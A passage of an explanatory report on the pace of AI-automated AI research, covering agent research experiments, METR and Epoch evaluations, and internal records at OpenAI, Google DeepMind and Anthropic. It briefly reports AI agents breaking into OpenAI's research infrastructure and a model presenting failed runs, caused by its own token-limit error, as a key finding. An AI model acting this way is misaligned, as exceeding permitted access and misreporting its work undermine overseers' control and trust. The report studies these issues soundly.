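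Because OpenClaw might have held the agents back, the researchers repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent managed its budget differently but no better, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It did improve by finding a real dataset to work with, but its experiments were again too small, and it made no original contribution. The failures therefore don't come from a single model or scaffold, though a better scaffold might still reduce them.

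The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that members of the team are known for their position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. The team recruited collaborators with other views and published the reviews. Ordinary conference reviewing is not very reliable either. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But bias and noise probably don't explain such low scores, since the reviewers pointed to specific faults and the AI reviewers found many of the same ones.

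The design may have encouraged negative results, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had failed. The human researchers also had much more time and computing power. More time would probably not have helped the agents, since they didn't use all they had, but more reasoning might have. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning, and its papers were too poor to send to the original authors. A setting that made the model think longer clearly improved the papers but didn't make them publishable.

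### METR's tests of judgment

METR's review of public models in November 2026 (Kinniment et al.) adds longer, more open-ended tasks to its earlier set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review* coverage, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

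In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can clear the bar by being competent, even if it doesn't test anything METR wants to know. In that case, models have improved a lot in a year but have not yet designed an evaluation that METR's staff would want to use.

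In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Grading an argument is closer to reviewing research than to doing it, so this result is a reason to be cautious about using AI reviewers as a source of reward. But philosophers also disagree about which arguments are good, and a model might be better at judging the evidence in a machine-learning paper.

These results are hard to compare with METR's time horizons. The trend in those horizons has held up well to outside checks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though a consistent error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have assigned its harder tasks to more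 skilled people, and that possible bias remains untested.

AI time horizons can double at a steady rate even if some doublings reflect larger gains in ability than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models. For AI models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian suggests that evaluators check how well human time predicts difficulty for AI whenever they add longer tasks. This check is especially important for open-ended tasks, where the hard part may be a single decision that takes a person very little time.

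Judgment tasks have no comparable scale yet. Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" can be ranked, but the distance between them is unknown. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Epoch AI gives models its own work

Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders applied the standards they expect of human work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

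The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgment. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments.

A model can run an experiment without understanding it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. An automatic check could easily have missed the error because the experiment had run and produced numbers.

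Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve by judging their own work.

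Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's capability index but 17 points apart on tasks from Epoch's own work. If gains on scored tasks carried over automatically, the two models should do about equally well on these tasks. The gap suggests that how well gains carry over depends partly on how a developer trains its models. But the set of tasks is small, and they all come from one organization with its own taste in charts and prose.

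### Why a failed standard can hide progress

A test that counts only acceptable work can stay at zero for a long time while models improve. Suppose a piece of work must meet $n$ requirements to be acceptable, and a model meets each one with probability $q$, independently of the others. The work is then acceptable with probability $q^n$.

| Requirements met on average | Acceptable work with 10 requirements | Acceptable work with 20 requirements |
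|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1% | less than 0.1% |
| 82% | 14% | 2% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

An increase from 65% to 82% hardly changes the number of acceptable results, but one from 82% to 95% changes it a lot. Progress is hard to see on a saturated benchmark because scores are near the maximum, and under a demanding standard because almost no results are acceptable.

Real requirements are not independent, and some are much harder than others. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% may mostly reflect the easier ones. If the remaining requirements all depend on the same missing skill, such as noticing that an experiment has failed, a model could get stuck at 82%, or one advance could let it meet them all.

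Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. Making a chart requires far less judgment than choosing an experiment, but the result shows that a model can meet Epoch's standard on some tasks.

### A lasting gap or a lag

The two possibilities predict different changes over time. Suppose that models' work on unscored research is as good today as their work on scored tasks was a year ago. If ability on scored tasks rises by one unit a year and ability on unscored research by $k$ units, the lag in years after a further $t$ years is

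$$L = 1+(1-k)t$$

If $k$ is 1, unscored research stays one year behind scored tasks. If $k$ is 1.5, it catches up after two years. If $k$ is 0.5, it is two years behind after two years, but by then it has reached today's level on scored tasks, so the gap can widen even while progress is rapid. Progress on unscored research would nearly stop only if $k$ were close to zero.

METR's ratings are the best evidence that progress doesn't stop at scored tasks, because models improved noticeably within a year on a task that calls for judgment. Epoch's results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Between the October and November rounds, the score for Anthropic's Fable models rose from 65% to about 82%, while the score for OpenAI's Astra models stayed at 65%. A month is too short to establish a trend, and part of the rise may not reflect real improvement if Epoch changed the tasks or the grading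 between rounds.

Some evidence also suggests that AI is improving more slowly at unscored research than at scored work. Epoch found acceleration only where answers are easy to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that benchmark-based forecasts increasingly overestimate the length of tasks that models can handle in real work.

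Failures that look basic can disappear quickly. Kirgis and colleagues supported their diagnosis with a test in which leading models did not get better at a complex board game over 30 trials, even though they could take notes on what they learned. But Mantell and Stewart report that in the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty within six months. Games have clear wins and losses, so this is weaker evidence about research, but it does show that poor planning over a long task need not be permanent.

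Gains on scored tasks are more likely to carry over to research without a score after a delay than not at all, and the delay is probably longer for some parts of research than for others. Developers could use scored tasks to train models to run a larger experiment before rejecting an idea, or to use the whole budget. Newer models already repeat borderline experiments in the NanoGPT speedrun. Deciding that a whole project has the wrong aim is harder to practice, and no test has yet shown models getting better at it.

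### What repeated tests with newer models could reveal

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They could not include Fable 5 in the first study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Testing a version with those limits would provide little evidence of what Anthropic's own researchers can do with the model.

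The repeat will need new questions because the Personas paper is now public, and a later model could have learned its findings in training. The evaluators should also give the new questions to Opus 4.8, since a newer model might do better only because the questions are easier. They could also mix the AI papers with human papers on the same questions to hide which ones come from AI, and have experts other than the original authors do some of the reviewing.

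Measuring a change in acceptance rates would take many more papers. Suppose reviewers would accept 10% of an old model's papers and 40% of a new one's. Evaluators would need about 32 papers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. At $3,000 per paper, running each model would cost up to $96,000, which an AI company could easily afford. Finding reviewers would be harder, because each review takes days and requires someone who knows the question well.

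Evaluators could see improvement sooner in the logs by recording how long an agent explores before it commits to an idea, how large its experiments are when it rejects one, and whether it ever starts a project over. If newer models did these things better and their review scores also rose, the failures of Opus 4.8 would look like a temporary lag. If newer models kept improving at engineering and speedrun tasks but still rejected ideas on weak evidence and never started over, the case for a lasting gap would be much stronger.

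Scores on shadow evaluations could also improve because of training on similar tasks. A developer could collect thousands of research papers with expert reviews and reward its models for writing papers that reviewers like. Scores might then rise without much improvement in other kinds of judgment. To check for this, evaluators could include tasks that developers are less likely to have trained models on, such as deciding which of several running projects to stop, and compare the models' choices with what happens to the projects later.

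## What the companies' own records show about the pace of AI research

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all described how AI affects their own research, and none has reported that progress slowed as public benchmarks saturated. Evaluators who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimate that its models are improving about twice as fast as they were before late 2025. Google DeepMind reported a steady pace in October 2026. OpenAI's figures are mostly about how its researchers use agents, which now finish far more of the work they are given. All three companies choose what to release, and most of their figures cover work with a clear result.

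### How to read a company's records

A company can measure the money it spends on agents, the code it writes, the experiments it runs, the tasks its agents complete or the capability of the models it produces. Any of these measures can rise without research getting faster. The table lists them from the weakest evidence of progress to the strongest.

| Measure | Why it could rise without faster progress |
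|---|---|
| Money spent on agents | The agents may achieve little |
| Code written | AI may write longer code for the same job |
| Experiments run | The company may have bought more chips, or may be testing worse ideas |
| Tasks completed | Researchers may be handing over easier tasks |
| Capability of new models | Developers may be training for the tests, or using more computing |

OpenAI has published two reports under the title *Research acceleration*. According to the September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the typical researcher used coding agents modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the highest daily bills at $23,000.

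The agents' total running time was below the researchers' working time until June. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science. The total includes time that agents spend stuck on bugs.

Code output is slightly better evidence. Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and tried several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

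A simple model shows how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose research output is proportional to $K^a$, where $K$ is the amount of useful code and $a$ is between 0 and 1, because code is only part of research. Eight times as much useful code then multiplies output by 2 if $a$ is one third, and by 2.8 if $a$ is one half. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same task, useful code increases only fourfold, and output is multiplied by 1.6 or 2, respectively.

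Experiments are closer to research results. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But the company's computing power also grew a lot in that period, so it's unclear from this figure how much of the increase came from agents.

One of OpenAI's more convincing signs that agents can fix real problems is that researchers now ask colleagues for help less often. Several teams held office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team ended its sessions. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and they don't appear to have moved to another channel run by people.

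### How many research tasks OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI also uses an AI classifier to review agents' sessions on tasks that researchers give them. The classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain.

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives the share of tasks that agents finished without help. The last two columns of the table show these rates as successes per failure, which makes changes from different starting rates easier to compare.

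| Estimated human time | Finished in March | Finished in October | Successes per failure in March | Successes per failure in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.54 |

In seven months, the success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. Agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

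Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved inference code, the software that runs a finished model. A program can check whether inference code gives the right output and how fast it runs, so the low success rate shows that agents can struggle even with work that is easy to score.

The figures also leave out tasks that agents finished with some help. In its September report, OpenAI found that a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. If that was still true in October, when agents finished 35% of these tasks alone, they would have finished more than 70% with or without help. Including assisted work also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would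 take a skilled researcher a few days, because it defines an intern as a system that works under human direction.

### How changes in delegation affect the success rate

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. In the made-up example in the table, every task would take a person three hours, but some are routine and others are hard.

| Situation | Share of tasks that are hard | Success on routine tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
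|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 40% | 5% | 33% |
| Much better model, harder tasks | 60% | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Same model, only routine tasks | 0% | 40% | – | 40% |

The overall rate rises from 33% to 40% in both cases, although the model has improved enormously in one and not at all in the other. OpenAI reports that its researchers are delegating more high-level and long tasks. Sorting tasks by length corrects for the longer ones but not for tasks that are harder at the same length, so the published rates may understate how much the agents have improved. But researchers also learn what agents are good at and may stop giving them tasks they are sure to fail, which would have the opposite effect. OpenAI could measure the two effects by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks researchers delegated in March.

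Leaving out uncertain outcomes matters more for open-ended research than for debugging, because a classifier can easily detect whether a bug is gone but often can't determine whether an analysis reached the right conclusion. Suppose it labels 30% of tasks uncertain and agents succeed at 46% of the rest. Their true success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The uncertain tasks probably include many of those that depend most on judgment.

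OpenAI's breakdown of agents' work suggests that agents still do little of the planning. It uses a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing them and communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, and their use for technical help and for monitoring runs grew noticeably. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the text they produced. That share would be low even if agents made many of the decisions, because deciding what to do next takes few words. But OpenAI also says that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

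### Google DeepMind reports a steady pace

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon, then its newest model, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

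The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view a few weeks later, in an interview published on November 29. The News International reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains.

Both statements may be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab needs more and more work to keep up the same pace, and AI could be doing much of it. Google DeepMind had also released newer models than Argon by the time of the interview, so the pace may have changed since October. The October statement is the stronger evidence because the company had measured capability over time, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no comparable figures.

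Google DeepMind's account also shows that AI can write most of a company's code without any visible change in how fast the company's models improve, so the amount of AI-written code is a weak measure of the pace of AI research.

### Naam's comparison of benchmarks with work inside companies

Naam's case against benchmark-based forecasts rests on 80% time horizons, the length of tasks that a model completes successfully 80% of the time. Naam uses a model's capability index score to estimate its expected horizon on METR's tasks, then compares that estimate with the model's record inside OpenAI or Google.

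For the same models, the benchmark-based estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*, an influential scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, overestimates these internal horizons by factors of 111 and 114, respectively. Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest models as of September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

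Twelve minutes seems hard to square with agents that finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. But success falls slowly as OpenAI's tasks get longer, so there is a wide range of lengths at which agents succeed some of the time. METR's type of curve makes the difference clear. It assumes that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the number of successes per failure by the same factor. Counting the two groups of tasks as 3 hours and 6 hours long, a curve through OpenAI's success rates gives these rough horizons:

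| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 54 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 21 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold. The 80% figures are extrapolated far beyond the two data points, so they could easily be very inaccurate. Still, they fit Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. By these figures, agents got much better at finishing some long tasks, but their reliability on short tasks improved much less.

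Naam records three replies from critics, one of which is that the capability index may be the wrong basis for the comparison. At Epoch's rough rate of five index points per doubling of METR's horizon, a 33-fold gap equals about 25 points, more than the 20-point difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A small error in the index couldn't explain the gap. A poor conversion from index points to hours might explain more of it, since METR considers even its own 50% horizons unreliable above 16 hours.

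Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. A large lead could explain why the strongest models' estimated horizon is so much longer than OpenAI's internal one, but not the 33-fold gap, which comes from comparing OpenAI's models with themselves.

A third reply is that researchers may delegate impossible tasks, either by asking for something that can't be done or by leaving out information the agent needs, while benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If a tenth of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to finish 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% at any task length, so it has no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon less, so it would make a fairer comparison.

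Differences in how people estimate task length could also widen the gap. METR times people who may never have seen the code, while someone at OpenAI estimating a task's length may be thinking of a researcher who knows the system well. The same job could then count as several hours on METR's scale and one hour on OpenAI's.

Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to assume that an agent with a long benchmark horizon can do a researcher's work unattended. But success rates on longer tasks are rising quickly inside OpenAI, so his evidence doesn't show that progress is slowing.

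### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest published evidence of faster progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around 15 Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use from August 12 to October 29. METR took no payment for the assessment.

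METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

Anthropic's main public evidence is AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

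When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that Anthropic's earlier progress was relatively slow, which could make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Training too closely to the benchmarks could also have inflated the estimate.

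### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks that other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, but that AI explains most of the current pace. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this conclusion. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

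The evidence METR could publish is inconclusive. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In informal Slack polls, some put their speed-up as high as 12-fold, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had thought about them only briefly. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample, broad questions and framing. METR's previous research also showed that people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

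METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, so most of its contribution seems to come from speeding up people's work. Researchers did report "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

More computing power for experiments may also explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but a company also needs chips to test ideas before it trains a model. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more computing for experiments. Counting this computing separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

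Tadepalli's starting point is a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress $P$ in software depends on research labor $L$, whether human or AI, and computing for experiments $E$:

$$P \propto L^{0.55}E^{0.45}$$

If labor and computing grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the resulting gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would attribute 44% to AI labor. But if Anthropic bought the extra computing only because AI had made it useful, AI also indirectly caused the part of the acceleration that came from computing. If Anthropic can't get more chips, one might expect most of the acceleration to continue based on METR's estimate alone, whereas on Tadepalli's account much of it would not.

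### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The removed evidence includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

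Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to put it together, so it is not simply stronger proof of the same point. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

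A company's public report can leave out details that matter for judging the pace of its research, as an episode from August shows. Anthropic's public risk report put the boost that AI gave to its research at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

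Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up in progress, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up and can plausibly attribute it to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

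### A single jump or a faster trend

An index can start rising faster because progress has sped up, or because one unusually good model has raised every later score. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a line of models above Anthropic's Opus series, was such a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the trend, could explain the data from public models alone. Adding scores from Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, which makes that explanation hard to maintain.

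A mixture of the two fits well. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. With a jump allowed at Mythos, the trend afterwards is 1.63 times as steep as before. If the faster trend starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it, the factor is 1.69.

A simplified example shows how a jump can inflate the estimate. Suppose models used to gain 15 points a year. The next year, they gain 5 points in a single jump and another 24 by otherwise improving 1.6 times as fast as before, for a total of 29. A straight line through that year would suggest that progress had become 1.9 times as fast. If there is no jump the year after, a forecast based on that line will be 5 points too high.

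The reanalysis also has weaknesses. It sorts models into families partly by guessing what some of the unnamed internal models are, and it has few data points after the jump. dprkay thinks progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached about twice the old rate. That would mean progress is still getting faster, which people don't usually conclude from a one-time jump.

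Public data show a similar pattern for an earlier advance. On the three public measures where Epoch AI found acceleration, the best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Several other upward-bending curves fit almost as well. Reasoning models were released during the earlier period that METR used for comparison, so METR's estimate is of a further acceleration, after the pace had already increased.

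### Whether progress slowed as benchmarks saturated

The published records show no general slowdown. Google DeepMind's index rose steadily, Anthropic's rose faster, and agents at OpenAI finished a larger share of their tasks. METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Kinniment and colleagues reviewed public models and also found that capabilities useful for AI research were improving rapidly.

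OpenAI's September report shows one sharp drop in research activity, caused by a security shutdown rather than saturated benchmarks. On July 20, after agents had broken into its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments and brought it back with tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning fell steeply while teams rebuilt their workflows. In August, new security rules cut computing for its Astra models by another 59% within a week. Researchers moved most of that computing to other models, so the total for the training OpenAI analyzed fell by only about 2%.

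Saturation makes the records less reliable. METR notes that the benchmarks behind AECI are increasingly saturated. Scores near 100% provide little information about capability, so the newest models' positions increasingly depend on the few tests that are still hard for them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that Epoch also recalculates the whole index whenever it adds results, which can change older models' scores. A bend in a trend could therefore appear or disappear as the set of tests changes. dprkay suggests that designers may create new benchmarks in response to the latest models, which might keep an index rising in a straight line regardless of how models' abilities change.

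OpenAI's task records can't saturate in the same way, because researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve. If OpenAI held the tasks fixed, the records would be a good place to look for a slowdown. They would still show little about open-ended research unless the company found a way to judge the uncertain outcomes it now leaves out. Anthropic's estimate is similarly limited because it covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely it tracks broader ability. Anthropic's index could therefore keep accelerating while the company's models got no better at deciding which research to do.

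## What else could slow progress: compute, harder ideas and human work

AI research could slow even if developers had plenty of training tasks and reliable rewards. Experiments might need more chips than a company can get, each improvement might take more work than the last, or people might hold up the research because they still make many decisions. A shortage of computing power for experiments is the most plausible of these limits, and forecasters disagree mainly about how far AI research could go without more chips.

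These causes would look different to someone inside an AI company.

| Cause of the apparent slowdown | What an insider would see |
|---|---|
| Saturated tests | Scores stay flat on old tests but rise on harder ones |
| Human work | Finished experiments wait for someone to decide what to do next |
| Too little computing | Experiments wait for chips, and progress picks up when new chips arrive |
| Harder ideas | The same effort brings smaller gains on every test |
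| Fading returns to reinforcement learning | Longer training helps less and less, even on fresh tasks |

### The work left to people

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall gain from speeding up part of a job. If AI does a share $a$ of the work $k$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/k}$$

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI speeds up 60% of the work tenfold. That part now takes 6 days instead of 60, and the rest still takes 40, so the project takes 46 days and goes 2.2 times faster. Speeding up the same part a hundredfold would shorten the project only to 40.6 days, which is 2.5 times faster, and the project would still take 40 days if AI did its part instantly.

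The picture changes as AI takes over the remaining 40%.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain with a tenfold speed-up | Overall gain with a hundredfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

If AI does its share of the work a hundred times faster than people, raising that share from 60% to 80% nearly doubles the overall pace of research, and raising it from 95% to 99% triples it. Human work could therefore hold research back for a long time and then stop doing so quite suddenly.

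Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times faster. To reach the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, AI would also have to speed up work that people still lead, or something other than labor would have to contribute.

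AI may never do all of the work of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts discussed several ways automation could go. In one, AI takes over more and more of the work, and faster progress soon removes the remaining bottlenecks. In another, called the "expanding pie", researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. People could then remain central even after AI had learned to do everything that researchers do today. A company could look for this by recording whether its researchers take on new kinds of work as fast as they hand over old ones.

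Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but researchers can do more of whatever becomes faster. Kwa uses this to test how strict the human bottleneck is. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of thinking and discussion. Even with instant coding, the researcher would have only twice as much time for thinking and discussion, so code output could at most double, but Anthropic's rose eightfold.

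Some of that increase could come from writing more lines for the same work. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing the increase by 1.8 still leaves a rise of more than fourfold, so a strict bottleneck looks unlikely. A looser bottleneck remains possible, because researchers may use AI to write code they could have done without, such as a tool that draws a diagram of their project's tasks.

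### Cotra's estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers

METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, and Cotra works out how much AI would have to speed up the company's researchers to cause this.

1. **From doubled progress to software gains.** Models improve through better software and through more computing for training. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so software has to supply the whole acceleration. If software used to account for two thirds of progress, it must now improve 2.5 times as fast, since $\frac{2}{3}\times 2.5+\frac{1}{3}=2$. If it accounted for half, it must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
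2. **From software gains to labor.** Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor $L$ and computing for experiments $E$ matter about equally, so that software progress is proportional to $L^{0.5}E^{0.5}$. If $E$ stays on its old trend, doubling software progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. **From the first months to today.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of faster progress, Cotra guesses that the boost is now about tenfold.

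A tenfold boost here means that researchers do everything, including thinking, ten times as fast. That is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers, because people in a big team get in each other's way and have to wait for each other.

An example shows why the third step matters. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.4 times as much research effort as the one before. At one doubling a year, effort has to grow by 40% a year, which a company might manage by hiring people and buying chips. If AI raises the pace to two doublings a year, effort has to double at once and then grow by 96% a year. Hiring and chips still increase effort by only 40% a year, so AI has to multiply it by 2 at the start and by 2.8 a year later.

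The result depends heavily on the equal weights in the second step. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt prefers a weight of 0.55 on labor but considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. The table shows the labor speedup that the second step would require under different weights.

| Weight on labor | Labor speed-up if software improves 2 times as fast | Labor speed-up if software improves 3 times as fast |
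|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |

A 39-fold speed-up is more than three times the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's informal staff polls. If labor has such a low weight, something besides AI labor has probably contributed, and Tadepalli suggests it may be extra computing for experiments. If labor and experiment computing both rose by the same factor above trend, a two- to threefold increase in each would be enough, rather than a four- to ninefold increase in labor alone.

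The required speedups are smaller when starting from METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models. If software accounts for two thirds of progress, it would have to improve 1.6 times as fast, and labor would have to speed up 2.6 times.

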